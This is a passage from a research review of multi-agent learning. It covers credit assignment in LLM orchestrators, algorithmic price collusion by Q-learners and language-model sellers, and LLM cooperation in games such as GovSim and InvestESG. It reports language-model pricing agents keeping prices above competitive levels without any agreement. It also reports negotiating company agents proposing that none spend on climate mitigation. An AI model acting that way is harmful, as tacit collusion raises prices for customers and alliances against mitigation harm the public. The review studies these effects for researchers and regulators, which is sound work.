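Serial collapse closely resembles agent B's trap. An orchestrator that can't yet divide tasks well gains little from delegating, so training may push it back to working alone before it improves. The report calls serial collapse a local optimum, which fits this reading. But Chenchen Zhang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, notes that Moonshot has not published enough detail for others to reproduce the training. Outsiders therefore can't tell how often the collapse would happen without the extra rewards, or which of those rewards prevents it.

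*SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models as orchestrators on eight kinds of task. Kimi K2.5 ran the most sub-agents at once, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved at least as much time with slightly fewer, and Gemini 3 Flash saved the most with a moderate number. Kimi K2.5 came ninth in average accuracy, although it was the best open model on two tasks that depend on delegating well. The benchmark used its own harness and sub-agents, which may have put Kimi K2.5 at a disadvantage. It also barred orchestrators from solving tasks themselves, so it couldn't test whether they would go back to working entirely alone. Still, the results suggest that rewarding an orchestrator for delegating increases the amount of delegation more than it improves the quality.

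### How far the small networks predicted this

Research on small networks had already shown that an agent can stop contributing when the whole team shares a reward, and this finding predicted what ReMA's reasoning agent did. Zhang and colleagues were still surprised, because most earlier work involved agents that act at the same time. They expected turn-taking to discourage laziness, since a useless reply also harms the turns that follow.

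The prediction of the cause was only partly right. In both kinds of team, the shared reward doesn't distinguish one agent's work from another's. But dividing by the number of turns comes from how researchers train language models in conversation, and small games with a fixed number of steps could not have revealed its effects. In Kimi K2.5, the sub-agents would go unused because the orchestrator had not learned to call on them, which isn't laziness in the original sense, even if the underlying trap is the same.

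A shared-reward benchmark with small networks can help identify the risk that a team will end up relying on one agent. It is much weaker evidence about how to prevent this in language models, partly because several of the standard remedies require too much compute when applied to them.

### What long text does to the remedies

The counterfactual baseline sums over every action an agent could have taken, of which there are eight in Gathering. A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens could write 10^500 different 100-token messages. Liu and colleagues point out that central value networks and value decomposition also scale poorly to such large spaces. They used the average reward of a group of sampled joint answers instead.

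Exact Shapley values require a result for every possible subset of the team. Two agents have four subsets, ten have 1,024 and a hundred have about 10^30. Removing one agent at a time takes far less computation, but a team of 100 would still need 100 extra runs for each attempt.

Those runs can be very long. Another survey, Chenchen Zhang's *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), cites a software-engineering setup in which agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per attempt. A hundred reruns of that length would use about 13 million tokens to assign credit for one attempt. Each rerun would also have to restore the files, web pages and other hidden conditions the agents had faced, and a transcript alone isn't enough to do that. Some methods instead use a language model to predict what would have happened, which takes less computation but gives only that model's estimate.

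Tests on short tasks may make credit assignment look easier than it is on long ones. Zhang's survey of language-model teams found that most academic experiments involve 10 to 100 steps, far fewer than the 1,500 that Moonshot reports. When a single final reward depends on more decisions, each decision's effect is harder to detect. Moonshot freezes its sub-agents, so fewer decisions need credit, but the sub-agents never learn from working together.

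## Pricing agents: one market game played by different kinds of learner

Since 2020, researchers have tested learners based on tables of numbers, neural networks, simple statistical rules and language models in nearly the same small pricing game, often with identical demand and costs. This makes the game one of the best ways to see what carries over from one kind of learner to another. Competition authorities follow the work closely because software that keeps prices high without any agreement between sellers is legal in most countries.

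### The game and its benchmark prices

In repeated price competition, or Bertrand competition, two or more sellers set prices at the same time in every period. Customers respond, and each seller collects its profit. The sellers can't talk to each other.

Most experiments use differentiated goods, which are similar enough to compete but different enough that a slightly dearer seller keeps some of its customers. With two sellers and the usual settings, the share of customers who buy from seller i is

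qᵢ = exp((2 − pᵢ)/0.25) / [exp((2 − p₁)/0.25) + exp((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1]

The 1 in the denominator represents the option of buying nothing. Each unit costs $1 to make, so seller i earns (pᵢ − 1)qᵢ per potential customer.

If the game lasted one period, each seller would choose the best price given the other's price. Both sellers do this when they charge about $1.47, the one-period equilibrium, where each earns $0.223. A monopolist who owned both products would charge about $1.92 for each and earn $0.337 on each, and the share of customers who buy nothing would rise from 6% to 27%. Economists call any price above the one-period equilibrium supracompetitive.

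When both sellers charge $1.92, either could cut its price to $1.66 and earn $0.412 in that period. But if its rival plays a trigger strategy and responds by charging $1.47 forever, the seller that cut its price would gain $0.074 once and then lose $0.114 in every later period. The cut is unprofitable if that seller's discount factor is above 0.39.

With identical goods, customers all buy from the cheapest seller, and sellers tied for the lowest price split the customers equally. A seller can gain by slightly undercutting any price above cost, so the one-period equilibrium price equals cost. The incentive to undercut is also much greater, since a tiny price cut nearly doubles a seller's profit.

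### What Q-learners do

Most later work builds on *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), by Emilio Calvano and colleagues. Their sellers were Q-learners with the same kind of update as the agents in Gathering, but they stored their estimates in a table instead of a network. Each agent received the prices both sellers had charged in the previous period. With 15 possible prices, there are 225 such pairs and 15 choices for the next price, so the table has 3,375 entries. The agents tried random prices at first, then did so less often as training went on.

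Calvano and colleagues measured the result by comparing average profit π with profit at the equilibrium and monopoly prices:

Δ = (π − π at equilibrium) / (π at monopoly − π at equilibrium)

A value of 0 means fully competitive profits and 1 means monopoly profits. Their agents reached prices and profits above the competitive level, although nobody had programmed them to cooperate. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, describe the strategies that led to this as resembling reward and punishment. When one agent cuts its price, the other charges less for several periods, and the punishment gradually fades.

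Learning this took around 1.5 million rounds, according to *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* (Luo, Schoepflin and Wang, 2026). The average price on Amazon reportedly changed every ten minutes in 2018, and at that pace the learning would take almost 29 years.

A seller could train its agent in simulation, but the agent would then meet rivals trained elsewhere. Luo and colleagues found that two separately trained Q-learners can earn less than competitive profits if neither keeps learning. Agents in Melting Pot had similar trouble with agents they had not trained with. Earlier studies found that when separately trained Q-learners keep learning, high prices can return after roughly 40,000 rounds.

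### How much depends on the algorithm

Small changes to Q-learning can prevent collusion. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner, 2025) surveys the disputes over when Q-learners collude. One group found that they don't if they explore enough. Another found that the outcome depends on whether agents update their estimates only for the price they charged or for every price. The survey also finds little evidence that sellers commonly use Q-learning.

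Deep reinforcement learning, which replaces the table with a neural network, often leads to lower prices. *Exploring Competitive and Collusive Behaviors in Algorithmic Pricing with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Deng, Schiffer and Bichler, 2025) compared three methods in the differentiated market, with 20 runs each. Pairs of Q-learners reached a Δ of about 0.6. Pairs using DQN, a neural-network version of Q-learning, reached about 0.1, and pairs using PPO, a policy-gradient method, stayed near 0.

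Deng and colleagues suggest that the order in which the algorithms learn from past periods explains the difference. A Q-learner updates after every period, so a run of high prices can reinforce itself. DQN learns from randomly chosen past periods, which breaks up such runs, and PPO changes its policy in small steps. This explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it by changing only the order.

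Some deep methods have produced high profits. In *How Market Volatility Shapes Algorithmic Collusion* (Sravon, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), two deep methods reached a Δ of 0.42 and 0.46 in a differentiated market, compared with 0.36 for Q-learning. But these profits may partly reflect unfinished learning, because each run lasted only 10,000 periods, and the Q-learner's exploration formula implies that it still chose more than a fifth of its prices at random at the end.

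Someone forecasting in 2020 how language models would set prices would therefore have expected high prices if they had studied small Q-learning agents, and competitive prices if they had studied small PPO agents.

### Language models in the same market

Fish and colleagues put language models into Calvano's differentiated market. In each period, every agent receives its unit cost, the last 100 periods of both sellers' prices, its own sales and profits, and the notes it wrote to itself in the previous period. It then writes new notes and sets a price. The prompt includes an instruction to maximise long-run profit, but not the demand formula or the fact that the rival is also a program.

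The main experiment used GPT-4, the only one of five models that reliably found the best price when it had no competitor. Pairs of agents played 21 games of 300 periods with each of two prompts. One prompt repeated that the agent shouldn't undermine profitability. The other encouraged risky experiments and mentioned that pricing below a competitor usually increases sales.

Both prompts led to prices above the competitive level. With the profit prompt, combined profits were close to the monopoly level, and some prices were higher than a monopolist would charge. With the sales prompt, the average price was $1.69 and Δ works out at 0.55, close to what Deng's team measured for Q-learners. The language models reached these prices within 300 periods, with no training in the game.

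When asked whether undercutting usually increases sales, agents with either prompt said yes 20 times out of 20, so the extra fact about sales doesn't explain why the prompts had different effects. The wording seems to have changed which considerations the agents acted on.

Another version of the sales prompt said that earlier profit is always better than later profit. In theory this should weaken cooperation, but the average price stayed at $1.69 and the agents' plans mentioned price wars more often.

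Prompt wording mattered even more in auctions where the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid. Earlier research had found that Q-learners hold their bids down in these auctions. GPT-4 agents often did the same when told in the prompt that lower bids mean higher profits, earning 11.5% of the item's value on average. When told that higher bids win more often, they bid nearly the full value and earned 0.6%.

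In the August 2026 version of the paper, Fish and colleagues tested GPT-5.2, which was released two years after the original experiment. With the profit prompt, its average price was $1.79 and its profits gave a Δ of about 0.43. It still priced above the competitive level, but its profits were further below the monopoly level than GPT-4's.

### Do language models punish price cuts?

Fish and colleagues looked for the cause in the agents' notes. Of 88,419 sentences in the agents' plans, only 239 mentioned price wars, and nearly all were about avoiding one. To test whether these sentences affect prices, they reset games to an early period, replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and erased its other notes. The next price rose by an average of $0.039, about 9% of the gap between the equilibrium and monopoly prices. Inserting sentences about undercutting lowered prices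 by almost the same amount, so erasing the notes can't explain both results.

Fish and colleagues also measured how agents responded to each other's prices. If the rival had charged 10 cents less in the previous period, an agent with the profit prompt charged about 1 cent less, and an agent with the sales prompt about 0.2 cents less. Agents also tended to stay near their own last price, so the response lasted for several periods. Fish and colleagues describe this as consistent with reward and punishment.

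The punishment is very weak, though. For the profit prompt, the estimates imply that if one seller cut its price permanently, its rival would eventually cut by only a fifth as much. If a seller went from $1.92 to $1.66, its rival would end up charging about $1.87, and the seller would earn $0.39 per potential customer, up from $0.34. The estimates come from ordinary price movements, and a deep cut might provoke a stronger reaction. But if the estimates are roughly right, prices stay high because the agents expect a price war, rather than because of any punishment they carry out.

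Simple learners can also reach high prices without punishing each other. The survey by Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner cites work in which Q-learners with no memory of past prices ended up charging more than the competitive price. It also describes pairs of agents using UCB, a method that favours less-tried prices. These agents sometimes raise and lower their prices together, which makes high prices look more profitable than they would be for a seller that raised its price alone.

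Language models therefore reached supracompetitive prices in the differentiated market, as Q-learners did, but possibly through a different mechanism, so the way to prevent high prices may also differ. More exploration prevents them in some Q-learning experiments, while for language models a regulator might do better to examine the prompt.

### Unequal sellers

In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether high prices survive when sellers differ. They used the same market with an open 32-billion-parameter model, a version of Qwen trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. Each pairing played ten games, and each game ended when the sellers' prices had stayed within 5% of each other for 100 periods, or after 1,000 periods.

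The prompt gave patient agents a discount factor of 0.95. It gave myopic agents a factor of 0 and told them to care only about immediate profit. In another pairing, both agents were patient but only one could see its rival's past prices. The researchers repeated these tests with GPT-5-mini, a commercial model, in five games per pairing. The table gives average prices and their distance from the $1.47 equilibrium.

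| Pairing | DeepSeek-R1 version of Qwen | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Two patient agents | $1.80 (+22%) | $2.31 (+57%) |
| Patient and myopic | $1.62 (+10%) | $2.00 (+36%) |
| Only one sees the rival's prices | $1.58 (+7%) | $2.09 (+42%) |
| Two myopic agents | $1.47 (about 0%) | $1.05 (−29%) |

Both kinds of inequality lowered prices for both models, as theory predicts. The sizes of the effects differed between the models, and so did their order. Unequal data had the larger effect on the Qwen model and the smaller effect on GPT-5-mini. Two patient GPT-5-mini agents also charged well above the monopoly price, so they earned less than they could have.

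Keppo and colleagues explain the effect of unequal data with a model in which a rival detects each price cut with probability ρ. The gain from one cut is $0.074 and the loss from punishment is $0.114 per period, so a seller needs a discount factor of at least

0.074 / (0.074 + 0.114ρ)

With a discount factor of 0.95, a seller should keep its price high even if its rival notices only one in 25 price cuts, so the formula predicts a collapse only when a rival notices almost none. The agent without price data could have noticed cuts indirectly through its own sales. But in the game that the paper describes in detail, it kept its price at $1.60 while its rival undercut it at $1.55. The theory correctly predicted the direction of the effect, but much of the effect may have come from an agent's failure to infer from its sales that its rival had cut its price.

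A difference in model size between the two agents had little effect on the final price. A 32-billion-parameter agent and a 14-billion-parameter agent, both patient, settled on a price 21% above the equilibrium, but took more than twice as long to reach it as two large agents did.

### More sellers

Keppo and colleagues also ran markets with three, four and five patient agents, and report prices 36%, 11% and 3% above the equilibrium. All three percentages are measured against the equilibrium price for two sellers, although each extra seller lowers the equilibrium price and raises the monopoly price. Calculating both prices for each market from the demand formula gives a fairer comparison.

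| Sellers | Equilibrium price | Monopoly price | Observed price | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $1.47 | $1.92 | $1.80 | 73% |
| 3 | $1.37 | $2.00 | $2.00 | 100% |
| 4 | $1.33 | $2.05 | $1.63 | 42% |
| 5 | $1.31 | $2.10 | $1.51 | 26% |

Three agents reached the monopoly price almost exactly. Prices fell with more than three agents, as economists would expect, but five agents still did not price competitively. They never settled on a common price, and even the lowest final price was about 15% above the equilibrium for five sellers.

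### Identical goods and the deployment interface

Most simple learners end up pricing near cost when goods are identical. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) tested seven of them in all 28 pairings, for ten million periods each. Cost was 0.10, customers would pay up to 0.36, and the sellers chose among 21 evenly spaced prices. With two sellers, the three lowest prices are equilibria. Of the 21 pairings without UCB, 20 ended with prices in that range, as did five of the seven with UCB. When both sellers used UCB, prices stayed near the highest available.

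Someone who had run only this experiment would probably have predicted that language models would compete prices down as well. Bichler and colleagues found that they do so under some deployment interfaces, even with the same model, Gemini 3 Flash. They compared these:

- The point-price interface, modelled on the design by Fish and colleagues, asks for one price every period. It shows the agent the last 100 periods in full, including its rival's prices.
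- The summary interface asks for a decision only every 25 or 50 periods. It shows how well each price has worked for the agent but hides the rival's prices. The agent returns a probability for each of the 21 prices, and ordinary code draws prices from them until the next decision.

When both sellers used the point-price interface, prices stayed high and customers kept only 15% of the total surplus (the value of the goods to customers minus the cost of making them). With the summary interface, prices fell close to cost and customers kept 95%.

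The researchers' choice of these settings could have exaggerated the contrast. They chose the 25-period version partly because it had played close to the equilibrium in earlier tests, so its low prices are not surprising. The 50-period version is better evidence because they chose it for high profits and prices, from candidates that had passed a quality check, and its prices still fell. It also used the same profit-oriented prompt as the point-price agents, so the prompt alone can't explain those agents' high prices.

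The team changed one part of the interface at a time in the differentiated market, running five games for each version, and found that prices depended much more on what the agents saw than on the form of their answers. Asking for probabilities instead of a single price left prices at the monopoly level. Hiding the rival's prices and summarising the history each roughly halved the distance from the equilibrium price, and doing both reduced it further. The full summary interface brought it down to 13% of the gap between the equilibrium and monopoly prices.

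When agents saw full histories and their rival's prices, at least 96% of their notes discussed the rival, for example by mentioning price wars, compared with at most 6% when they saw summaries and the rival's prices were hidden. Notes aren't a reliable record of how a model reaches its decisions, but the difference fits the pricing results.

The researchers also built a simple rule that imitates agents that use the 25-period summary interface. It mostly repeats its recent prices, favours those that have been profitable, and rarely tries higher ones. In new games it came closer to the language model's final prices than any alternative they tested. A small learner can therefore be a good proxy for a language model in this market if the interface limits the model to learning from its own sales. The rule couldn't reproduce the high prices under the point-price interface, but the researchers didn't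 design it to.

The result that most standard learners produced with identical goods thus carried over under one interface but not another. It would also have been wrong for some simple learners, since pairs of Q-learners in Deng's market for identical goods reached a Δ of about 0.5.

### When different kinds of agent meet

Markets that mix different kinds of agent often behave differently from markets with only one kind. Two Q-learners can keep each other's prices high. Deng and colleagues trained Q-learners in pairs, then froze one and gave it a new rival that was still learning with DQN or PPO. The frozen Q-learner was easy to exploit. It kept charging about $1.75 to $1.80, while its rival settled near $1.60 and earned more per product than a monopolist would.

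Keppo and colleagues paired a patient language model with a Q-learner. At the end of the games, the lower of the two prices averaged 2% above the equilibrium when the Q-learner was frozen and 8% when it continued to learn. They conclude that mixing algorithms prevents collusion, because prices never stayed within 5% of each other for long enough to meet their test for it. But a Q-learner whose price keeps jumping would not meet that test even if prices were high. The 8% is slightly higher than the 7% for two language models with unequal data.

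In the market for identical goods, Bichler and colleagues matched language-model agents using the 25-period summary interface against four standard learners. The language models took 71% to 72% of the total profit, mostly by charging less. The games lasted 2,000 periods, but standard learners with limited feedback can take from 100,000 to ten million periods to settle. A forecast based on where such learners settle is therefore of little use for a market that changes before they do.

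A point-price language model agent did worse against a fast learner that used the rival's price to calculate what every possible price would have earned. The learner priced just below the agent's high prices and took 71% of the profit. After about 200 periods, the agent stopped keeping its price high and both prices fell sharply. The team ran this matchup only once, as it did each matchup between different interfaces.

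In those tests, one agent used the point-price interface while the other received summaries and returned probabilities every period. When the second agent could see its rival's prices, both stayed near the maximum, and the second agent took two thirds of the profit by sometimes pricing one step lower. When it couldn't see them, the market price averaged 0.26 instead of 0.36, still far above cost. It could learn from its own sales that high prices worked, because its rival kept returning to them. Testing an interface only against copies of itself would not have revealed these results.

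Adding sellers didn't reliably lower prices either. Four point-price agents held the maximum price from period 74 on, while three agents with mixed interfaces ended near cost. Each result also comes from a single game.

### A direction that carried over

Hiding rivals' prices lowered prices for several kinds of agent. Deng and colleagues found that in the differentiated market, Q-learners that remembered only their own last price ended up near the equilibrium, while those that also saw their rival's last price stayed well above it. Hiding one seller's prices from the other also lowered prices for both language models in Keppo's study, and hiding rivals' prices from both sellers lowered prices for Gemini 3 Flash.

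The size of the effect varied widely, from a fall of about 10% for GPT-5-mini to a return almost to the equilibrium for the Q-learners. However, Q-learners that remembered more of their own past prices charged more even without seeing their rival's. Someone who had studied only Q-learners could still have predicted which way the language models' prices would move, but not how high they would be or whether punishment kept them there.

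### Petrol stations

*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024), by Stephanie Assad and colleagues, provides the best-known field evidence, from German petrol stations. According to the survey by Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner, margins rose by 28% in local markets with two stations when both adopted pricing software, but did not change at stations without local competitors. The increase probably came from weaker competition, because software that was simply better at finding the most profitable price should also have raised margins at stations without competitors.

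Keppo and colleagues add that margins rose only when all local competitors had adopted the software, and suggest that incompatible algorithms may prevent coordination. This fits their experiments, but a station that still sets prices by hand differs from a Q-learner in many ways.

The petrol data make it more plausible that the high prices seen in small simulations can also occur in real markets. They can't show that the simulations found the right cause, because margins alone don't reveal what the software had learned or how it would have responded to a price cut. The study measured the effects of earlier pricing software, so it also doesn't show what language models would do at the same stations. Records of how each station responded when a neighbour lowered its price would better test whether the software punishes price cuts as Calvano's agents did.

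## How language-model agents differ from agents trained in the game

The language models in the pricing experiments kept prices high without ever training in that market. Most deployed agents don't train where they work either. That weakens the last premise of the argument from a small game to a larger system, which is that nothing in the larger system cancels the cause of the behaviour. At least five features of language-model agents could cancel it:

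- they start with habits from human text;
- they can talk freely with each other;
- many of them run on the same model or on similar ones;
- they adapt to what is in their context while their parameters stay fixed;
- their operators give them roles and goals in a prompt.

### Habits from human text

In *Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2025), five models played 1,224 ten-round games against each other. Each game had two players and two actions, and the models read the payoffs in a short paragraph. GPT-4, the strongest of the five, did well in the Prisoner's Dilemma, mainly because it never cooperated again after its partner defected once. Against a program that defected in the first round and cooperated in the other nine, GPT-4 cooperated once and then defected nine times. With payoffs of 10, 8, 5 and 0, this earned GPT-4 90 points and its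 partner 10. If it had kept cooperating, it would have earned 72 and its partner 82.

A small network trained against the same program would also learn to defect, so this result is what we would expect from RL, unlike the results for Battle of the Sexes. In that game, two players score only if they choose the same option. Each has a different favourite, which earns it 10 points, while the other option earns it 7. People often solve this by taking turns. When GPT-4 played against a program that took turns, it chose its own favourite every time and earned 50 points over ten rounds. It would have earned 85 by following the program's pattern.

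When Akata and colleagues asked GPT-4 to predict its partner's moves, its predictions were correct from round five onwards. But it didn't use these predictions to choose its own moves until a new prompt told it to predict first and choose afterwards. Training on reward should remove this flaw in any agent that remembers the last round, because matching the partner earns 7 points and failing to match earns nothing.

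*Nicer Than Humans* (Fontana, Pierri and Aiello, 2024) tested Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 in Prisoner's Dilemmas of 100 rounds against programs that cooperated at random with a fixed probability. The models' moves could not affect the programs' behaviour, so defecting in every round would have scored the most. None of the models did this against every program. Llama 3 cooperated in fewer than 30% of rounds if the program ever defected, but in nearly all rounds if it never did, even though that program would not have punished a defection.

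This roughly matches the trigger strategy. If its partner cooperates 90% of the time, a trigger player will see a defection after about ten rounds and then defect for the remaining ninety. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 were more forgiving, especially towards programs that defected less than 30% of the time.

These models are old, so their specific behaviour is a poor guide to that of current models. But models still vary widely. Affonso found that later ones differed much more in when they cooperated than in how they competed.

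Human behaviour may be the best proxy for the behaviour of a model that imitates people. *Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation across experiments* (2025) reports that suitably calibrated models reproduce the overall pattern of human cooperation, even when the prompt doesn't give them a persona. The researchers also registered predictions for versions of the games that the human experiments had not covered. Calibration is important because an uncalibrated model might have any of the habits described above.

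### One word before the hunt

In a Stag Hunt, each player needs some assurance that the others will hunt stag too, and talking can provide it. Madmoun and Lahlou (2025), in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, had four different language models play a four-player version. Without messages, the models cooperated 0% of the time. When each could first send a single non-binding word, the rate rose to 48.3%. Two stronger models, GPT-4o and o1-preview, also failed completely without messages and coordinated perfectly with them.

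Language models share a language from the start, whereas small networks have to invent meanings for the messages they send. An experiment with small networks and no messages would have correctly predicted that the four models would fail to coordinate, but it couldn't have shown how easily one word would help.

In groups made up of two pairs, each from one model family, the models cooperated about as often without messages (52.2%) as with them (50.0%). Messages still helped these groups by preventing failed hunts. The average payoff rose from 17.9 to 30.0 and no longer varied between games.

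More cooperation doesn't always leave a group better off. Madmoun and Lahlou also ran a ten-round game in which four players could pay into a common pot and then pay to punish each other. When the pot grew by a factor of 1.6, messages raised contributions from 48% to 71% but lowered the average payoff from 184 to 128. Players who signalled that they would cooperate became targets for exploitation and punishment.

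With a factor of 4, messages raised contributions from 55% to 100%, and payoffs rose slightly. This is weak evidence that messages overcome the temptation to hold tokens back. If four players share the pot equally, as they usually do in this game, a factor of 4 returns each token in full to the player who contributed it, so nobody gains by keeping tokens.

### A lake and a house full of rubbish

GovSim, which Giorgio Piatti and colleagues introduced in 2024, tests whether language models can manage a shared resource. In its best-known version, five agents fish in a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they choose their catches privately, see what everyone took, and talk. The remaining fish then double, up to 100 tons, but if fewer than five tons are left, the fishing ends for good. Five agents that take ten tons each can fish indefinitely. If they take 20 each, they empty the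 lake in the first month, before their first discussion.

*Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025) repeated part of the original study. GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o again kept the lake stocked for all 12 months, as did a newer open model, DeepSeek-V3, while the smaller models emptied it in one or two. Several of the failing models did much better after the researchers added a sentence warning that the stock would shrink if everyone took more than a stated amount. With that warning, GPT-4o-mini lasted 12 months instead of one.

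Silverio et al. (2026), in *Reproducibility Study*, found that a newer model with only 14 billion parameters could sustain the resource. They also found that the added sentence helped mainly because it contained a number, rather than because it made agents consider what would happen if everyone acted alike. So GovSim had partly been testing whether the models could work out the sustainable catch.

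Curvo and colleagues then kept the game's underlying mathematics but rewrote its setting, so that the agents shared a house and had to clear out rubbish before it became unlivable. Of the 11 models tested in both versions, three sustained the lake for a year in every run, and eight sustained the house. In the house, agents sometimes discussed a rota, as human housemates might, which they never did at the lake. Small networks would have received the same numbers in both versions, so their behaviour could not have predicted the difference.

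Identical agents also tend to make the same mistakes. Five copies of GPT-4o-mini took 20 tons each, and the lake was empty after a month. A single copy among four DeepSeek-V3 agents also overfished at first, but enough fish survived for the group to discuss the overfishing, and the copy then reduced its catch. All of these runs lasted the year. With two copies, only one run in three lasted the year, and with three copies the lake always collapsed in the first month. The result also depended on the other agents' model. When one copy of GPT-4o-mini played with four GPT-4-turbo agents, the lake lasted less than four months on average.

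### What a model takes from its context

A language model with fixed parameters has to work out what to do from the record of play in its prompt, and a longer record can make this harder. When Fontana and colleagues had Llama 2 play a partner that always defected, it stopped cooperating within about ten rounds. It went on defecting if the prompt contained only the last ten rounds, but if the prompt contained the whole history, it gradually resumed cooperating and always cooperated after the 50th round. A Q-learner would not resume cooperating, because each round of cooperating with a defector would lower its estimate of what cooperation earns. The length of the record did not affect Llama 3 or GPT-3.5.

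Madmoun and Lahlou tried to prepare their models for the ten-round game with punishment by having them play shorter games first. After each game, Claude Opus 4.1 wrote a strategic lesson that went into the next prompt. Groups that played the full series earned 27% less in the final game than groups with no preparation.

The series began with three-round Prisoner's Dilemmas, in which defection makes sense. Many agents wrongly extrapolated from these small games to a larger one, expecting betrayal even though it had more rounds and players could punish each other. This pessimism appeared in 62% of the reasoning that the researchers classified. When they replaced the lessons with generic advice, such as to consider the options carefully, the pessimism almost vanished and groups earned more than those with no preparation.

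Language models, including some much newer ones, also explore very little. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?*, Choi, Li and colleagues (2026) had an agent pass 50 arithmetic questions, one at a time, to either of two partners. One partner answered correctly 60% of the time and the other 50%, which the agent could discover only by trying them. In 30 runs per model, Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4 and GPT-5 tended to settle on one partner within a few rounds and stay with it, even when it was the worse one. UCB, one of the simple rules from the pricing experiments, tried both and came to favour the better partner.

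Even a careful agent would sometimes choose the wrong partner in this test, because after 25 questions to each, the better partner would be ahead only about 72% of the time. But a careful agent would also keep checking, which the language models rarely did. In more realistic tasks, prompting the models to explore often worked less well than picking partners at random, while a method similar to UCB improved their results substantially.

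Small RL agents explore because their designers build exploration into the learning rule. If such agents learn to find good partners in a benchmark, that is weak evidence that language models will too.

### Companies, investors and a changing climate

In the most direct comparison, RL agents, language models, a central planner and people all play the same game. *Evaluating LLM Agents as Human Simulators in Climate Social Dilemmas* (2026) uses InvestESG, a MARL benchmark that Xiaoxuan Hou and colleagues released in 2024. In the paper's version, three companies and five investors play for ten steps, each representing a decade.

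The companies' capital grows at every step, but droughts, heat waves and other climate events become more likely over time, and each event destroys some of every company's capital. A company can spend part of its capital on mitigation, which makes future events less likely for everyone. Since it bears the whole cost of this and the others share the benefit, each company would prefer the others to pay. Mitigation also raises a company's ESG score, a public measure of its environmental, social and governance record. Investors choose which companies to fund, and each tries to maximise

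profit rate + w × average ESG score of its companies

where w is how much that investor values sustainability.

Each RL company and investor learned from its own reward over 80,000 games, with three random seeds. The planner was a single RL agent that controlled all the companies' capital and maximised total profit, with no investors to attract. The language models, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, had no training in the game. At each step they read a description of the situation and chose an action, then saw the result and wrote themselves advice for the next step. Three people also played the companies in a single game.

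| Who ran the companies | Spending on mitigation |
|---|---|
| RL agents | little |
| Central planner | the level that maximised total profit |
| Language models, basic prompt | far above the planner |
| Language models with a table of costs and benefits | closer to the planner, but still above |
| Language models, climate wording removed | less than with climate wording, but still above the planner |
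| Language models that could negotiate | much less than without negotiation |
| Language models, with about half of the investors uninterested in ESG | less than with neutral investors, and for GPT-4.1 less than the RL agents |
| Three people | similar to the language models |

With the basic prompt, the language models spent more on mitigation than even a planner concerned with everyone's profits would. A researcher who had studied only the RL agents would have expected companies to spend too little.

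The table of costs and benefits tested whether weak arithmetic explained the overspending. In one example, it showed that investing 5% of a company's capital would cost $0.83 trillion and prevent an expected loss of $0.048 trillion. Both models spent less when given the table, which the study takes as a sign that numerical reasoning was part of the problem. However, the table covered only the next period, so it left out later benefits and might have discouraged spending just as much in an agent that was perfect at arithmetic.

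The neutral version replaced mitigation with "Option1" and kept the same payoffs. Spending fell, so some of the original spending probably came from what the models had learned about climate change. But the neutral prompt also changed each company agent's job from Chief Sustainability Officer, as in the basic prompt, to decision-maker, which could account for some of the fall.

When the companies could negotiate before each decision, they devoted more than half of their dialogue to building alliances, and some proposed that no company spend anything on mitigation. Competition for investors made this attractive. Companies that spend on mitigation partly to beat each other's ESG scores can all save money by agreeing to keep the scores low, much as sellers gain by agreeing not to undercut each other. Talking helped the fishing agents protect their lake, but they had no investors to compete for.

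The study's main text and a caption differ on how negotiation affected mitigation. The main text says mitigation ended up closer to the planner's level, which would mean that negotiation corrected an excess. The caption says it moved towards the RL agents' level, which would mean that negotiation left the companies as a group with less protection than was in their interest.

Investors' preferences affected both kinds of agent in the same direction, although the level of spending differed. Hou and colleagues had found that RL companies did little about climate change unless investors placed substantial value on sustainability. To test this with language models, the researchers gave ten investor agents motives based on a survey of more than 2,000 real investors, 48% of whom saw no reason to invest in ESG. The language-model companies also spent less when many investors were uninterested.

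One sentence in each investor's prompt moved GPT-4.1's companies from far above the RL agents to below them. The comparison isn't exact because the RL companies faced different investors, but it shows how much a ranking of RL agents and language models can depend on the prompt.

The similarity to people is much less certain, because it rests on three players and one game. The players also faced investors whose choices were copied from recorded language-model play and matched to the companies by ESG rank. These investors could respond to a change in the companies' ranking, but not to the size of the gaps between the companies' scores.

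It is also unclear how long the difference between RL agents and language models would last if the language models were learning too. The RL agents had 80,000 games to learn that spending less increased their reward. Reward training made small language models defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and it might make them spend less here too.

### When users do the learning

Operators can also use a prompt to give agents a general attitude. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), three models wrote strategies for social dilemmas under either a selfish or a collective prompt. Each model described a strategy in words and turned it into a program, so the researchers could simulate groups of up to 256 players without calling the model for every move.

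Models behaved quite differently when given the same instruction. In a public goods game, GPT-5.4 Mini's collective strategies cooperated 67% of the time across all the histories tested, while its selfish strategies cooperated 9% of the time. For Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the figures were 39% and 14%.

These programs never change, but the people who use them can switch to others. Willis and colleagues simulated 512 users who tended to copy the model and attitude of anyone earning more. They measured welfare on a scale from 0% for the worst possible total payoff to 100% for the best. In the public goods game, welfare settled at 65% when users played in groups of four but at 4% in groups of 64, where only 11% of users still had a collective prompt. Results in the other two games were also much worse in the larger groups.

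Part of the difference comes from the payoffs. The game doubles each contribution and divides it equally, so a player who contributes one point loses a net half a point in a group of four and 0.97 points in a group of 64. The players also couldn't communicate or identify each other, so they couldn't use most of the remedies real users might try.

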